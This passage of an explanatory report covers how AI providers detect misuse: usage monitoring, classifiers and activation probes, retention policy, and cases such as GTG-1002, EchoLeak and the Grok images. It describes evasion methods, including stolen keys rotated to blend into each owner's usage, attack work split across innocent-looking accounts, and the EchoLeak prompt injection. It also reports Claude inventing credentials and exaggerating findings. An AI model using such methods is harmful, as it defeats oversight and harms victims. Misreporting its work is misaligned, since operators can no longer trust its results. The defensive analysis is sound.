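FOTC could not have settled this from the cost data and had to ask the customer, which knew what its staff were doing. Google lets customers mark a spike as expected on its ordinary warnings but not on its early ones. Marking spikes this way helps its detector adapt.

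A false alarm wastes a phone call and also makes people less likely to read the next alert. This is a serious objection to simply lowering the alert threshold, especially for a provider with millions of accounts, where theft is rare and unexpected but legitimate usage is much more common. Rosada's firm limits the problem by suppressing duplicate alerts and sending each alert to a named person who knows the customer.

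Counting the wrong thing can also cause false alarms or hide a theft. Nambi points out that a five-word prompt can now set off complicated and expensive work, so the number of requests is a poor guide to the bill. A monitor of AI usage has to track cost, or the amount of text the model processes, as well as the number of requests.

### Rivals who spread their requests across thousands of accounts

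Usage records can also expose misuse that isn't meant to run up someone else's bill, such as illicit distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and developers often do it legitimately to make a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Anthropic calls it illicit when a company does it covertly, without permission and on an industrial scale. In September 2026 it attributed such campaigns against Claude to seven AI companies based in China. Anthropic competes with these companies, and the figures come from its own logs.

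Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, and a company requesting millions of answers from one account would stand out. The companies therefore went through intermediaries, who opened thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards, or used stolen keys. Accounts belonging to Alibaba, for example, used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from people's homes. An honest customer might use any of these, but it is harder to find an innocent explanation for thousands of accounts that use the same combination and send similar amounts of traffic at the same times.

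Dividing Anthropic's figures by the number of accounts shows why it needs to look at groups:

| Company | Requests or exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | Nearly 3 million on the busiest day | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 in ten days | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 in 20 days | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 in ten days | 5,380 | About 6 |

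An alarm on each account's request volume might catch Alibaba's accounts, but it would miss Moonshot's, which averaged fewer requests a day than many people send to a chatbot. Even the 860 requests a day from an Alibaba account could come from a legitimate company whose software calls Claude every couple of minutes.

Banning the accounts one by one doesn't work well either. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Alibaba's campaign, the largest that Anthropic has measured, reached more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a network before acting, so that it can remove the whole network at once. The switch between groups can help with this, because accounts that become busy just as others go inactive probably have the same user.

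Traffic alone can't show that someone is training a model, because a company that builds a popular app on Claude may also send millions of requests. Anthropic uses classifiers to recognise attempts to extract the model's abilities, and some of its evidence clearly came from the prompts. Alibaba, for instance, added the same instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. Anthropic used usage patterns to find suspicious groups of accounts and the content of their requests to work out their purpose.

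### Servers that produce no bill

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machine pays for the machine no matter who uses it, so an intruder's use doesn't raise the bill. There may also be no limit on use.

Many such machines are open to anyone. Clark, who directs threat research at Sysdig, cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models, in more than 130 countries. Ollama has no password protection unless the server's owner adds it.

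Researchers find out who is looking for these servers by setting up decoys that look like carelessly exposed AI systems and recording everyone who connects. Pillar Security, where Cohen and Fogel work, ran decoys in December 2025 and January 2026 and recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day. Attempts began within hours after a server appeared in the public search engines that list machines on the internet.

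A decoy avoids false alarms from legitimate spikes in usage, because nobody has legitimate work to do on it. But it can only show what attackers are trying, not which real servers they have taken over. Not all 35,000 sessions were attempts to steal computing power. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for servers that connect models to files, databases and other tools. Cohen and Fogel think those attackers wanted a way into companies' networks.

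Clark reports that on June 12, 2026, Sysdig's researchers saw someone use an exposed Ollama server to run an automated hacking tool for about eight and a half hours. The tool sent its full instructions with every request, so the researchers could reconstruct how it worked. It requested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models that Ollama can't supply, so its owner had apparently switched from paid services to a free one. All its targets were private practice systems, and Clark leaves open whether the tool had a legitimate purpose.

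An ordinary owner of that server would have noticed, at most, that the machine was busier than usual. Usage monitoring can still work there, because a server can count requests even if nobody charges for them, and Clark recommends watching for unusual volumes. But a server tends to be exposed because nobody is looking after it, so requiring a password would help such an owner more than better monitoring would.

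### Thieves who stay within the normal range

During several break-ins, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole keys for AI services. They used one of the keys for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, breaking into a French retail chain, probing an online identity service and continuing an attack on a nonprofit. One affiliate also used the key to work on a shop for stolen payment cards.

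Anthropic doesn't report how much the hackers used the key or what led to their detection. Perhaps nobody was watching the account, or the attacks were small compared with the owner's work. Hackers can do serious damage with a key without using it heavily. Anthropic lists "cover" among the things a thief gains from a key, because the thief's activity appears under the owner's name.

Heavy use can also go unnoticed if the account is large enough. The thief who stole from METR took an average of about $29,000 of usage a day, a little less than the app studio lost on its worst day, but METR's own evaluations used so much that the theft did not stand out.

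A French-speaking hacktivist whom Anthropic investigated in spring 2026 built a tool to get around this kind of monitoring. It found exposed keys and rotated requests among them, so that the traffic blended in with each owner's usage. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. A cumulative sum might have detected the small excess on one key if the hacktivist had used it long enough. The prompts were far more conspicuous, because they asked Claude for help breaking into the systems of European political parties, think tanks and news organisations.

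## The case for watching what users ask and what models produce

Prompts and outputs often show what someone wanted a model for or what they planned to do next, which bills and victims' logs seldom do. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes a person in Bangladesh who used Claude to invent political news for livestreams aimed at rural voters. Viewers saw only the videos, but the program that sent the requests was called "fake_news_3.py", and the operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake".

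Other operators have been just as frank in their prompts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes people, probably in China, who had ChatGPT write social media comments in the voices of ordinary Americans. They also asked it to polish their work reports, which explained whom they wanted to influence and how they planned to keep their fake accounts running. One user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with coordinated comments.

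A provider may also learn of an operation before it has hurt anyone. Anthropic points out that a social media company usually sees an influence campaign once the posts are circulating, while an AI provider may see someone choosing the targets and drafting the material. One pro-government operator in Kenya was already preparing fake grassroots posts for the 2027 election. "Before harm" can overstate how early the detection comes, though. Anthropic says it disrupted a French advertising agency's network of about 70 invented news sites before the network had built a real audience, but the network had already published at least 8,913 articles.

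### From the first filter to the ban

Providers check content in stages. Cheap automatic checks cover nearly everything, and people look at very little.

Live classifiers act first, checking each prompt when it arrives and the output as the model produces it, so they can stop a harmful answer before it reaches the user. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic's most capable models now have classifiers that block requests for plainly prohibited work, such as developing ransomware. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* describes a gentler approach from June 2026, which sent risky questions about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of blocking them. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions.

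Probes work on the model's internal activity instead of its words. As a model processes each token (a word or part of one), it computes long lists of numbers called activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes taking these numbers from a layer in the middle of the model and training a small classifier on them. In its simplest form, the classifier multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

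score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. Researchers set w and b by training on examples labelled harmful or harmless. If the score passes a chosen threshold, the system can intervene.

A probe needs little computing of its own because the model has already done most of what is required. It is harder to fit into a live service, where one pass through the model may process parts of many customers' requests, arranged differently at each step. *Undercurrent* (2026) presents software that tracks which activations belong to which request. It supports inline probes, which can stop an answer midway, and asynchronous probes, which run separately.

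Next, a language model reads the conversation, which is a slower check. Researchers disagree somewhat about how much this adds. The Gemini researchers report that their probes outperformed language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), published ten months later, describes probes used alone as less accurate than such classifiers, which is why developers often pair the two. Cyber misuse may be an especially hard case because permitted defence so closely resembles forbidden attack. The later team improved its probe by giving it a running memory and training it on long records of agents at work.

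Suppose a service runs a probe on a million conversations and sends the 1% it flags to a classifier, and the probe uses a ten-thousandth as much compute per conversation as the classifier. The classifier reviews 10,000 conversations, and the probe uses as much compute as another 100 reviews, so the total is about 1% of the compute needed to run the classifier on everything. But if the probe catches 90% of real misuse and the classifier recognises 90% of the misuse it receives, together they catch only 81%. The classifier can clear a false alarm but can't recover a conversation that the probe didn't flag, so it makes sense to set the probe's threshold low and leave the finer judgement to the classifier.

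All of this happens within seconds or minutes, but some misuse takes longer to become recognisable. Providers therefore also search stored conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage and data extortion as examples of campaigns that the company's classifiers can recognise only by examining many requests together. Unlike a live filter, an offline search can also apply a new rule to old conversations.

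Investigators then try to identify which accounts belong together. The Bangladeshi operator used 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic traced the 70 French news sites to one operator through the infrastructure they shared. Investigators can also use evidence from outside the provider. OpenAI connected two groups of accounts on X partly because both had quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. An account in one group had also posted images from an operation OpenAI exposed in 2025, but OpenAI judged that this was not enough to establish a connection.

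Human investigators do much of the work at this stage. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, they establish what someone was doing and how, then identify who was responsible if the evidence allows. They ban the accounts, use the findings to improve the classifiers and, where relevant, share the findings with governments and other companies. Some investigations start with a tip from one of those companies.

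Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) shows how one case can change the first stage of detection for later ones. A criminal had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data and demand ransoms, potentially from at least 17 organisations in a month. After banning the accounts, Anthropic began building a classifier for that kind of activity and gave other companies technical details that could help them recognise it.

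### Finding patterns without reading every conversation

A provider with millions of conversations can't have staff read them all, and most customers wouldn't want it to. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, was an early attempt to learn what people were doing with a model by reading summaries of groups of conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) sets out how it works:

1. A language model extracts a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details.
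2. A second model converts each description into numbers, so that similar requests have similar values, and the system groups them into clusters.
3. The system discards clusters with few conversations (fewer than 50, for instance) or few users.
4. A third model writes a summary of each remaining cluster.
5. A fourth grades the summary for privacy from 1 to 5, where 1 means it contains direct identifiers such as names and 5 means it contains only general details.

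An analyst might learn from such a summary, without opening any conversations, that many people are asking for the same kind of fake product review. This can reveal a type of misuse that nobody had thought to build a classifier for.

The third step makes Clio much less useful for finding a lone attacker. A person who plans a serious crime in a dozen conversations won't form a cluster of 50, so the system will discard the group an investigator would want. This is sensible for a tool meant to protect privacy, since a small group is easier to trace to a person. But the protection isn't complete, and *CLIOPATRA* is about extracting private information from summaries of this kind.

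Misuse teams need to be able to trace a cluster of conversations back to individual users, because those are who they can ban. For its strongest models, Anthropic currently keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days and uses software to analyse them together. By default, no employee can read them. If the software flags something, one of a small set of approved reviewers can open it, and a log that reviewers can't alter records each access. Privacy under this system depends on limiting who reads a suspicious conversation, whereas Clio was meant to make reading conversations unnecessary.

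### What 832 banned accounts had been doing

Guru and colleagues at Anthropic studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had found the accounts, but the researchers don't report how many each found. They chose these accounts from a larger group of banned accounts because there was enough detail to match the activity to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

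They wrote a summary of each account's activity and extracted the techniques from it, which produced 13,873 observations. Most people were using Claude to prepare for attacks:

| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
| --- | --- |
| Building attack tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software | 54.9% |
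| Moving between machines inside a victim's network | 6.5% |

The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together scores for the person's threat profile, how much Claude contributed to the harm they sought, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so someone who has built working malware but has no known victim scores zero. A provider hoping to act before there is a victim needs that person to score above zero.

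On this measure, the share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also saw more people using Claude for work inside networks after gaining access.

Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of the risk score was 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques a person used was about as uninformative, with a correlation of 0.27. Knowing whether someone used the chat interface or a coding agent didn't help either, since 80% of the people studied had used Claude Code.

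A model can supply skills its user lacks, so the number of techniques an account used was a weaker warning sign than what the person wanted done. The median account used 16 techniques, which Guru and colleagues say might have suggested a well-funded, mature operation five years earlier. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move through a victim's network had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

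Some of that gap may exist because the score counts impact, and someone already inside a network is closer to having an impact. The sample could also understate the importance of skill if skilled attackers are better at avoiding detection, since fewer of them would be among the accounts Anthropic caught. Still, the finding is useful for designing monitors. A monitor that looks for expert language or an unusually wide range of techniques would miss many of the people Anthropic considers most dangerous. Anthropic has since extended its classifiers and probes to the activities associated with high scores.

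### GTG-1002: an espionage campaign in pieces

The account with the maximum score of 100 belonged to GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The account used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk users had tried. It differed from them in using a system that let Claude carry out most of an attack by itself.

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A person entered a target, and copies of Claude Code then mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. The person reviewed the findings and approved the break-in. Claude then collected passwords, searched databases and sorted the stolen material by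 its value to intelligence officers. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

The group had told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for legitimate security firms. It also divided the work among many accounts, and the separate tasks looked harmless. Perhaps the most serious technical objection to content monitoring is that a classifier can label every request correctly in isolation and still miss an attack like this.

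Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, described the detection at a December 2025 congressional hearing, published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Anthropic was running several automated systems, including cyber classifiers and YARA rules, which search for patterns typical of known malicious software. One of these systems, which Graham did not identify, raised an alert that led to an immediate human investigation. Anthropic's report attributes the detection to the "sustained nature of the attack", so the persistence of the activity mattered as well as its content.

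Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it identified them, so some could have stayed active for up to 24 days after the first confirmed attack. Earlier activity may have gone unconfirmed. MITRE, which maintains ATT&CK, dates the campaign only to September.

Software making several requests a second can do a lot in two weeks. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked why it had taken that long, and suggested that any request to find a system's vulnerabilities should be flagged immediately. Such a rule would have caught some of GTG-1002's work. It would also flag security staff who make the same request about their own systems every day, and reviewers would have to distinguish them from the spies.

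It is better to detect attacks split into innocent-looking parts by examining the parts together. After the case, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began working on early detection of autonomous attacks and new ways to investigate operations spread across many accounts. It had also used Claude to analyse the data from the investigation, because people could not have read all the evidence in ten days unaided. People were still needed to recognise what the alert meant.

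In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, argues that the early stages of the attack took place inside Anthropic's systems, where the targets' security teams could not observe them. That is true of the planning and the writing of attack code, but less true of the reconnaissance, because Claude was scanning the targets' own systems and scans can appear in a target's logs. Each target could at best have noticed the activity against its own systems, while Anthropic could find all 30 targets.

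### GTG-20006: a view across many victims

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a second espionage group, GTG-20006, whose activity matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. One operator spoke Russian and used the name "JackPoterz". The group was mainly interested in Ukraine, military drones, and people connected with European defence and US foreign policy.

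The group used AI to choose targets, set up phishing sites, run commands on victims' machines and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components. In another theft, it obtained the development software for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built, who supplied its parts and what product was coming next. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

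The group attacked some targets as a way to reach other people. It broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to its own servers, which tried to install malware on their devices. It also took over WhatsApp accounts and copied conversations in Russian and Ukrainian. The targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.

Anthropic had the requests behind the hotel attacks, the drone-related thefts and the phishing, and its investigators could identify more than 20 targeted organisations, including some that appeared only in the group's plans. A hotel guest whose phone behaved oddly would have had little reason to connect it with a drone manufacturer's missing email, although Microsoft did describe the hotel method publicly in July 2026.

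Content monitoring had another advantage in this case. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had recognised its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until the products no longer recognised it. A victim relying on a list of known malware would keep missing the new versions. But the group used Claude to rebuild the malware, so each attempt to hide it from victims gave Anthropic more evidence.

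The case is weaker evidence that a provider will notice in time. Anthropic doesn't say what first led it to GTG-20006, or when the group started and stopped. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and the thefts show that the group had done considerable damage before the disruption. Without the group's start and stop dates, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it detected the group quickly but after the damage was done, or whether the evidence was in the logs for months before Anthropic noticed it.

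### Who may read the conversations

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, employers and marriages, and companies give them legal files and unreleased code. Someone who objects to a provider searching this material may still object when software does the searching. The software can mistakenly send a private conversation to a human reviewer, and a thief could steal stored conversations or a court could demand them.

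Anthropic responds by limiting how long it keeps conversations as well as who can read them. It deletes the retained conversations after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. This period affects which attacks it can find. GTG-1002 was discovered within two weeks, so its early requests would still have been available. If a group spread the same work over six months, only part of the pattern would be available at any one time.

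Business customers had a more practical objection. Many had contracts under which the provider kept none of their prompts or outputs, but in June 2026 Anthropic made the 30-day rule a condition of using its Mythos-class models, including Fable 5. Banks, law firms and drug companies may face legal limits on who can see their information.

Anthropic has since offered a compromise, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, in which the customer can keep the records in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and sends any flags to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Anthropic planned to make the system broadly available in autumn 2026, and let eligible customers use Fable without retention until it was ready.

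This sends the alert to the people most likely to know whether an odd burst of activity was planned, which METR and the reseller FOTC both needed to find out. It works badly if the customer is the wrongdoer, because the flag then warns them. Anthropic reduces that risk by offering the system only to eligible organisations. Linking one attacker's activity across companies could also become harder, depending on how much the flags reveal.

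Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI is testing a different arrangement, Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions and sends a narrowly defined safety signal to OpenAI itself. OpenAI would thus learn of a problem even if the customer chose not to report it, but would have less information than an investigator with the full conversation. Software has to process the customer's text under either scheme, so a customer who objects to any automated inspection, however private, will have to use an unmonitored model.

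### Defenders who look like attackers

A provider that becomes stricter after a case like GTG-1002 will turn away more genuine security testers, whose job is to find weaknesses before criminals do, and may ban some of them. A ban can also cut off a whole team from a tool it relies on every day.

The study of 832 accounts doesn't estimate how many bans were mistakes. Its sample couldn't support a good estimate, because the researchers selected accounts with detailed evidence of malicious activity, and wrongful bans are more likely where the evidence is thin. The figure for Fable 5 suggests that a cautious classifier can divert many harmless sessions. If it diverted even 4% of sessions, it is hard to believe that all of those involved an attack.

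The main reply to the objection is that diverting a session is much less harmful than closing an account. A provider can send an uncertain request to a weaker model, ask a person to review a more worrying pattern, and reserve bans for cases an investigator has confirmed. Anthropic also lets security professionals apply to its Cyber Verification Program so they can continue work that would otherwise look suspicious.

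Verification has to involve more than accepting what people say about themselves, because GTG-1002 got Claude to cooperate by lying about who it was. Anthropic reports that criminals have already tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. An attacker who succeeded would have an account on which suspicious requests were expected.

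## The case for relying on reports from outside

A scammer can draft a message with one company's model, send it over another company's network and collect the money through a bank. The model's provider may be able to see the drafting. The victim has probably never dealt with the provider, but can notice the missing money without knowing anything about AI.

Outsiders can also notice harm no matter which model someone used. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that offenders increasingly seemed to use several models. One operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. Each provider would see at most part of that work, while a social media company could see the finished videos.

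The outsiders fall into four groups: users of the AI system, victims, other companies, and researchers or journalists. They hold quite different evidence.

### What a lead from WhatsApp uncovered

In 2026, a lead from WhatsApp prompted OpenAI to investigate a scam operation in Cambodia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) doesn't reveal what the lead contained. The scammers talked to their targets on WhatsApp, among other apps, and used ChatGPT to write and translate many of the messages.

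Following the lead, OpenAI found a network of accounts probably based in or around Poipet, a city that public reporting has often linked to scam compounds. The network ran investment, romance and gambling scams, and posed as the police to demand fines. It often combined these schemes, so someone who answered a dating profile might later receive an offer to invest in gold. It also used ChatGPT to forge passports, legal notices and confirmations of share purchases.

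A victim of the fake romance would have known about the romance and perhaps the gold, but not about the fake police officers. OpenAI could connect them because the same network of accounts produced all of it. It also found records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines, and conversations that mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. Some of the scammers may therefore have been trafficked. OpenAI banned the accounts and shared its findings with other companies and the authorities.

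OpenAI might have found this network without help. Classifiers can flag content such as forged passports and fake police notices, and scammers aren't always careful. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes another Cambodian network in which someone gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice.

A second case in the February report is a better argument for outside leads. Meta tipped OpenAI off about an operation that turned out to involve a single ChatGPT account, probably Russian, whose user wrote articles about African politics. Many of the articles appeared on African news sites under the name Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no credible evidence that Godsin exists, and the author's photograph matched one on a St Petersburg law student's profile.

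A single ChatGPT account used to write opinion pieces is hard to distinguish from an ordinary one. Meta had more evidence because the user's work also appeared on Facebook pages that posed as local news outlets. Some of those pages had administrators in Russia, and one called "Kenya Watchtower" was originally called "Farmtown5".

OpenAI's threat reports from February, June, July and August 2026 describe eleven cases. OpenAI credits an outside lead with starting the investigation in only two of them, the Cambodian scam and the Godsin articles. The true number may be higher, because most of the other accounts don't explain what first drew OpenAI's attention. Both leads came from the same corporate group, since Meta owns WhatsApp. That may reflect how much of the world's messaging Meta handles, or just a good working relationship between two teams.

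### How quickly people noticed Grok's images

Users were the first to publicly report misuse of Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X. In late December 2025, Grok gained an "edit image" button, and some people used it to undress women and children in photographs. Many complaints followed on X, according to the German broadcaster DW. The people who made the images had no reason to complain, but Grok posted the images publicly, so the women in the photographs and anyone else could see them.

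Journalists and researchers followed within days. Dawn's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot is facing widespread backlash on X* (2026), published on January 6, reports that Reuters and other outlets had documented many cases the week before. On January 5, the research group AI Forensics published an analysis of 20,000 of Grok's images, using data from December 25 to January 1. About half showed people, mostly women, in minimal clothing. Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, also contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later.

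The company acted more slowly. Grok's account posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards" and a promise of an urgent fix, but a chatbot's post is poor evidence that anyone was working on one. On January 9, X limited image editing to paying users, who could still use it to undress people (Futurism, 2026). X did not announce until January 14 that Grok would stop editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Tracking regulator responses to the Grok undressing controversy*. That was two to three weeks after the button appeared.

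The New York Times (2026) estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, put the total at about 3 million in 11 days, including about 23,000 images of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. These estimates average roughly 200,000 to 270,000 images a day. At that pace, Grok would have made around two million more between AI Forensics' first report and the January 14 announcement. The real number was probably lower, because AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images with minimal clothing had fallen below 10% by January 13–14.

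Outsiders noticed this misuse quickly, and faster detection would have helped only if X had acted on it. They could see it largely because Grok posted the images publicly. AI Forensics and Wired tested Grok's separate app and website and showed that these could produce far more explicit images than the version on X, but outside researchers couldn't count the images that other people were making there in private.

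### Victims who notice the fraud but not the model

The victim of a breach may be the only party that can tell something is wrong, as METR was when someone stole its key. Victims of misuse more often notice the harm without knowing that AI was involved.

One group of scammers used ChatGPT to pose as at least six fictitious law firms, and as real lawyers and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. They offered to recover fraud victims' lost money, then charged them fees. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms warned the public. The FBI's alert came out in August 2025, about six months before OpenAI described the operation. An impersonated firm can recognise the fraud from the misuse of its name, and can warn people without knowing which tools the scammers used.

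Governments have been in a similar position. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a Russian group that ran a supposed Latin American think tank and spread fakes. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, it released a fake recording of a state water company employee saying the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. In March, a fact-checker had already rebutted a video claiming that Ecuador was secretly recruiting its citizens to fight for Ukraine.

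The Bolivian government could counter the rumour, but only OpenAI could find and close the ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI announced that it had done so in October, citing the fact-checks and denials as evidence of how far the fakes had spread. It rated the operation's impact at 5 out of 6, while most campaigns it tracks score 1 or 2. Outside reports can therefore be useful even when they don't start an investigation, because a provider's logs may contain a plan without showing whether anybody believed the result.

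### A flaw in Microsoft's Copilot

Researchers can sometimes report a weakness before anyone exploits it. In January 2025, the security researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw, later named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. An attack would have worked like this:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded as if they were meant for the human reader so that Microsoft's filters don't recognise them.
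2. The employee later asks Copilot about something related, and Copilot retrieves the email along with genuine company documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts confidential information from those documents into the web address of an image.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends the information to the attacker.

The flaw could be exploited without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, disclosed it in June and said that it had affected no customers. If that is right, monitoring had no attack to find, and the flaw was found only because someone outside the company looked for it.

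Aim Labs used coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately and keeps the details from the public while the company repairs it. A company with a disclosure programme publishes where to send reports, what testing it permits, and often how soon it will reply. Bug bounties also give skilled hackers a lawful way to earn money from their skills, and the programme's rules give them some assurance that the company won't treat them as criminals.

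The arrangement suits flaws that have a definite fix. It would have helped less with Grok's images, because Grok was doing what its users asked, and the remedy was to decide what the product should allow. Keeping the problem secret would also have been pointless, since the images were already public. Even the Copilot flaw took about four months to fix, and an attacker who discovered it could have used it in that time.

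### What makes a report usable

Suppose someone tells a provider that a chatbot helped to cheat an elderly relative. Even if the message is true, it may give investigators almost nothing to search for. A user who was in the conversation can supply a session identifier, a code that leads straight to the stored record. A victim has no such code, but may have the scammer's email address, phone number, payment details or exact words.

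A single detail from an outside report can be enough to lead a provider to an account. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of accounts whose activity overlapped with that of hackers security companies were already tracking. In at least one case, the email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing emails. A recipient who forwarded one of those emails to OpenAI would have given it an address to match against its account records.

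A report that quotes the exact wording helps when the provider still has the output. OpenAI found six tweets from a single ChatGPT response on six different X accounts. A platform could start from the tweets and ask OpenAI to search for the response that produced them. The search has to tolerate small changes, though. The writer behind Dr Godsin published one article with ChatGPT's long dashes stripped out, which garbled the text and would have made a search for an exact match fail.

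Users should keep the whole conversation, since a screenshot leaves out what came before and is easy to fake. The provider should copy its own record of the conversation as soon as a report arrives. Under Anthropic's 30-day retention limit, for example, an investigator who opens the report in the sixth week may have no record to compare it with.

The report then has to reach someone who can close an account or switch off a feature. Public attention does not ensure that it will, since complaints about Grok were visible on X itself for weeks. An official reporting channel may also be too narrow. The legal definition behind California's portal, for example, would exclude both the Cambodian scam and the Grok images.

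Scammers also set up fake channels for reporting fraud. The group that impersonated lawyers was linked to a copy of the FBI's complaint site, where the button for filing a complaint led to an impostor's account on the messaging app Telegram.

People who report incidents also need protection, and the kind depends on who they are. A researcher who tests a model's safeguards may be breaking its terms of use and could lose an account or face a lawsuit, so some companies promise not to punish testing in good faith. A woman reporting a fake nude of herself needs to know who will see it. Workers in the Cambodian operation probably had the best information about it, and some of their conversations touched on whether people forced to run scams could face prosecution. A trafficked worker has little reason to report anything without some assurance about prosecution.

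### Harm that outsiders can't trace

Some targets have no reason to suspect anything. In one operation, people probably based in China used ChatGPT to draft emails inviting US state officials and policy analysts to take on paid consulting work. A recipient would have seen a flattering, somewhat vague job offer. OpenAI could see that the user had asked for subtle psychological cues and for reassurance to lower the recipient's sense of risk, but it couldn't establish whether anyone had sent the emails.

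People can work for an operation without knowing it. The Russian group's think tank employed staff in Latin America, and OpenAI found no sign that they knew who was behind it.

Evidence can also be public for months without anyone reporting it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a self-styled institute whose website listed well-known figures such as Noam Chomsky and published what looked like original research. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. One, on migration, was attributed to an Australian professor of food science. The site had existed since February 2025, but OpenAI believes that nobody had exposed the campaign before its own report in August 2026. Few people were reading the institute's posts, which probably explains why it had little influence and why nobody complained.

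Sidhu and colleagues' argument that thinly spread harms come to light only through the people affected is therefore less encouraging than it may sound. If those people can't tell that anything has happened to them, they won't report it, however good the reporting channel is.

### False and malicious reports

People can abuse a reporting channel that is open to anyone. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to polish reports on a campaign against dissidents. According to those reports, the campaign's staff posted abuse at a dissident called Hui Bo on X, provoked him into arguing back, then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI couldn't confirm that they had sent the complaints, but X had restricted his account by late November 2025. The user also described some false reports supported by AI-generated screenshots, and an attempt to get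 a platform to remove material with forged US county court documents.

AI providers can be targets too. Accounts on X that were probably fake claimed that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. OpenAI says the claims were entirely false. It found no evidence that the claims spread beyond X or that any genuine account with a large following repeated them. A provider still has to check such claims, because customers might be the first to notice a real leak.

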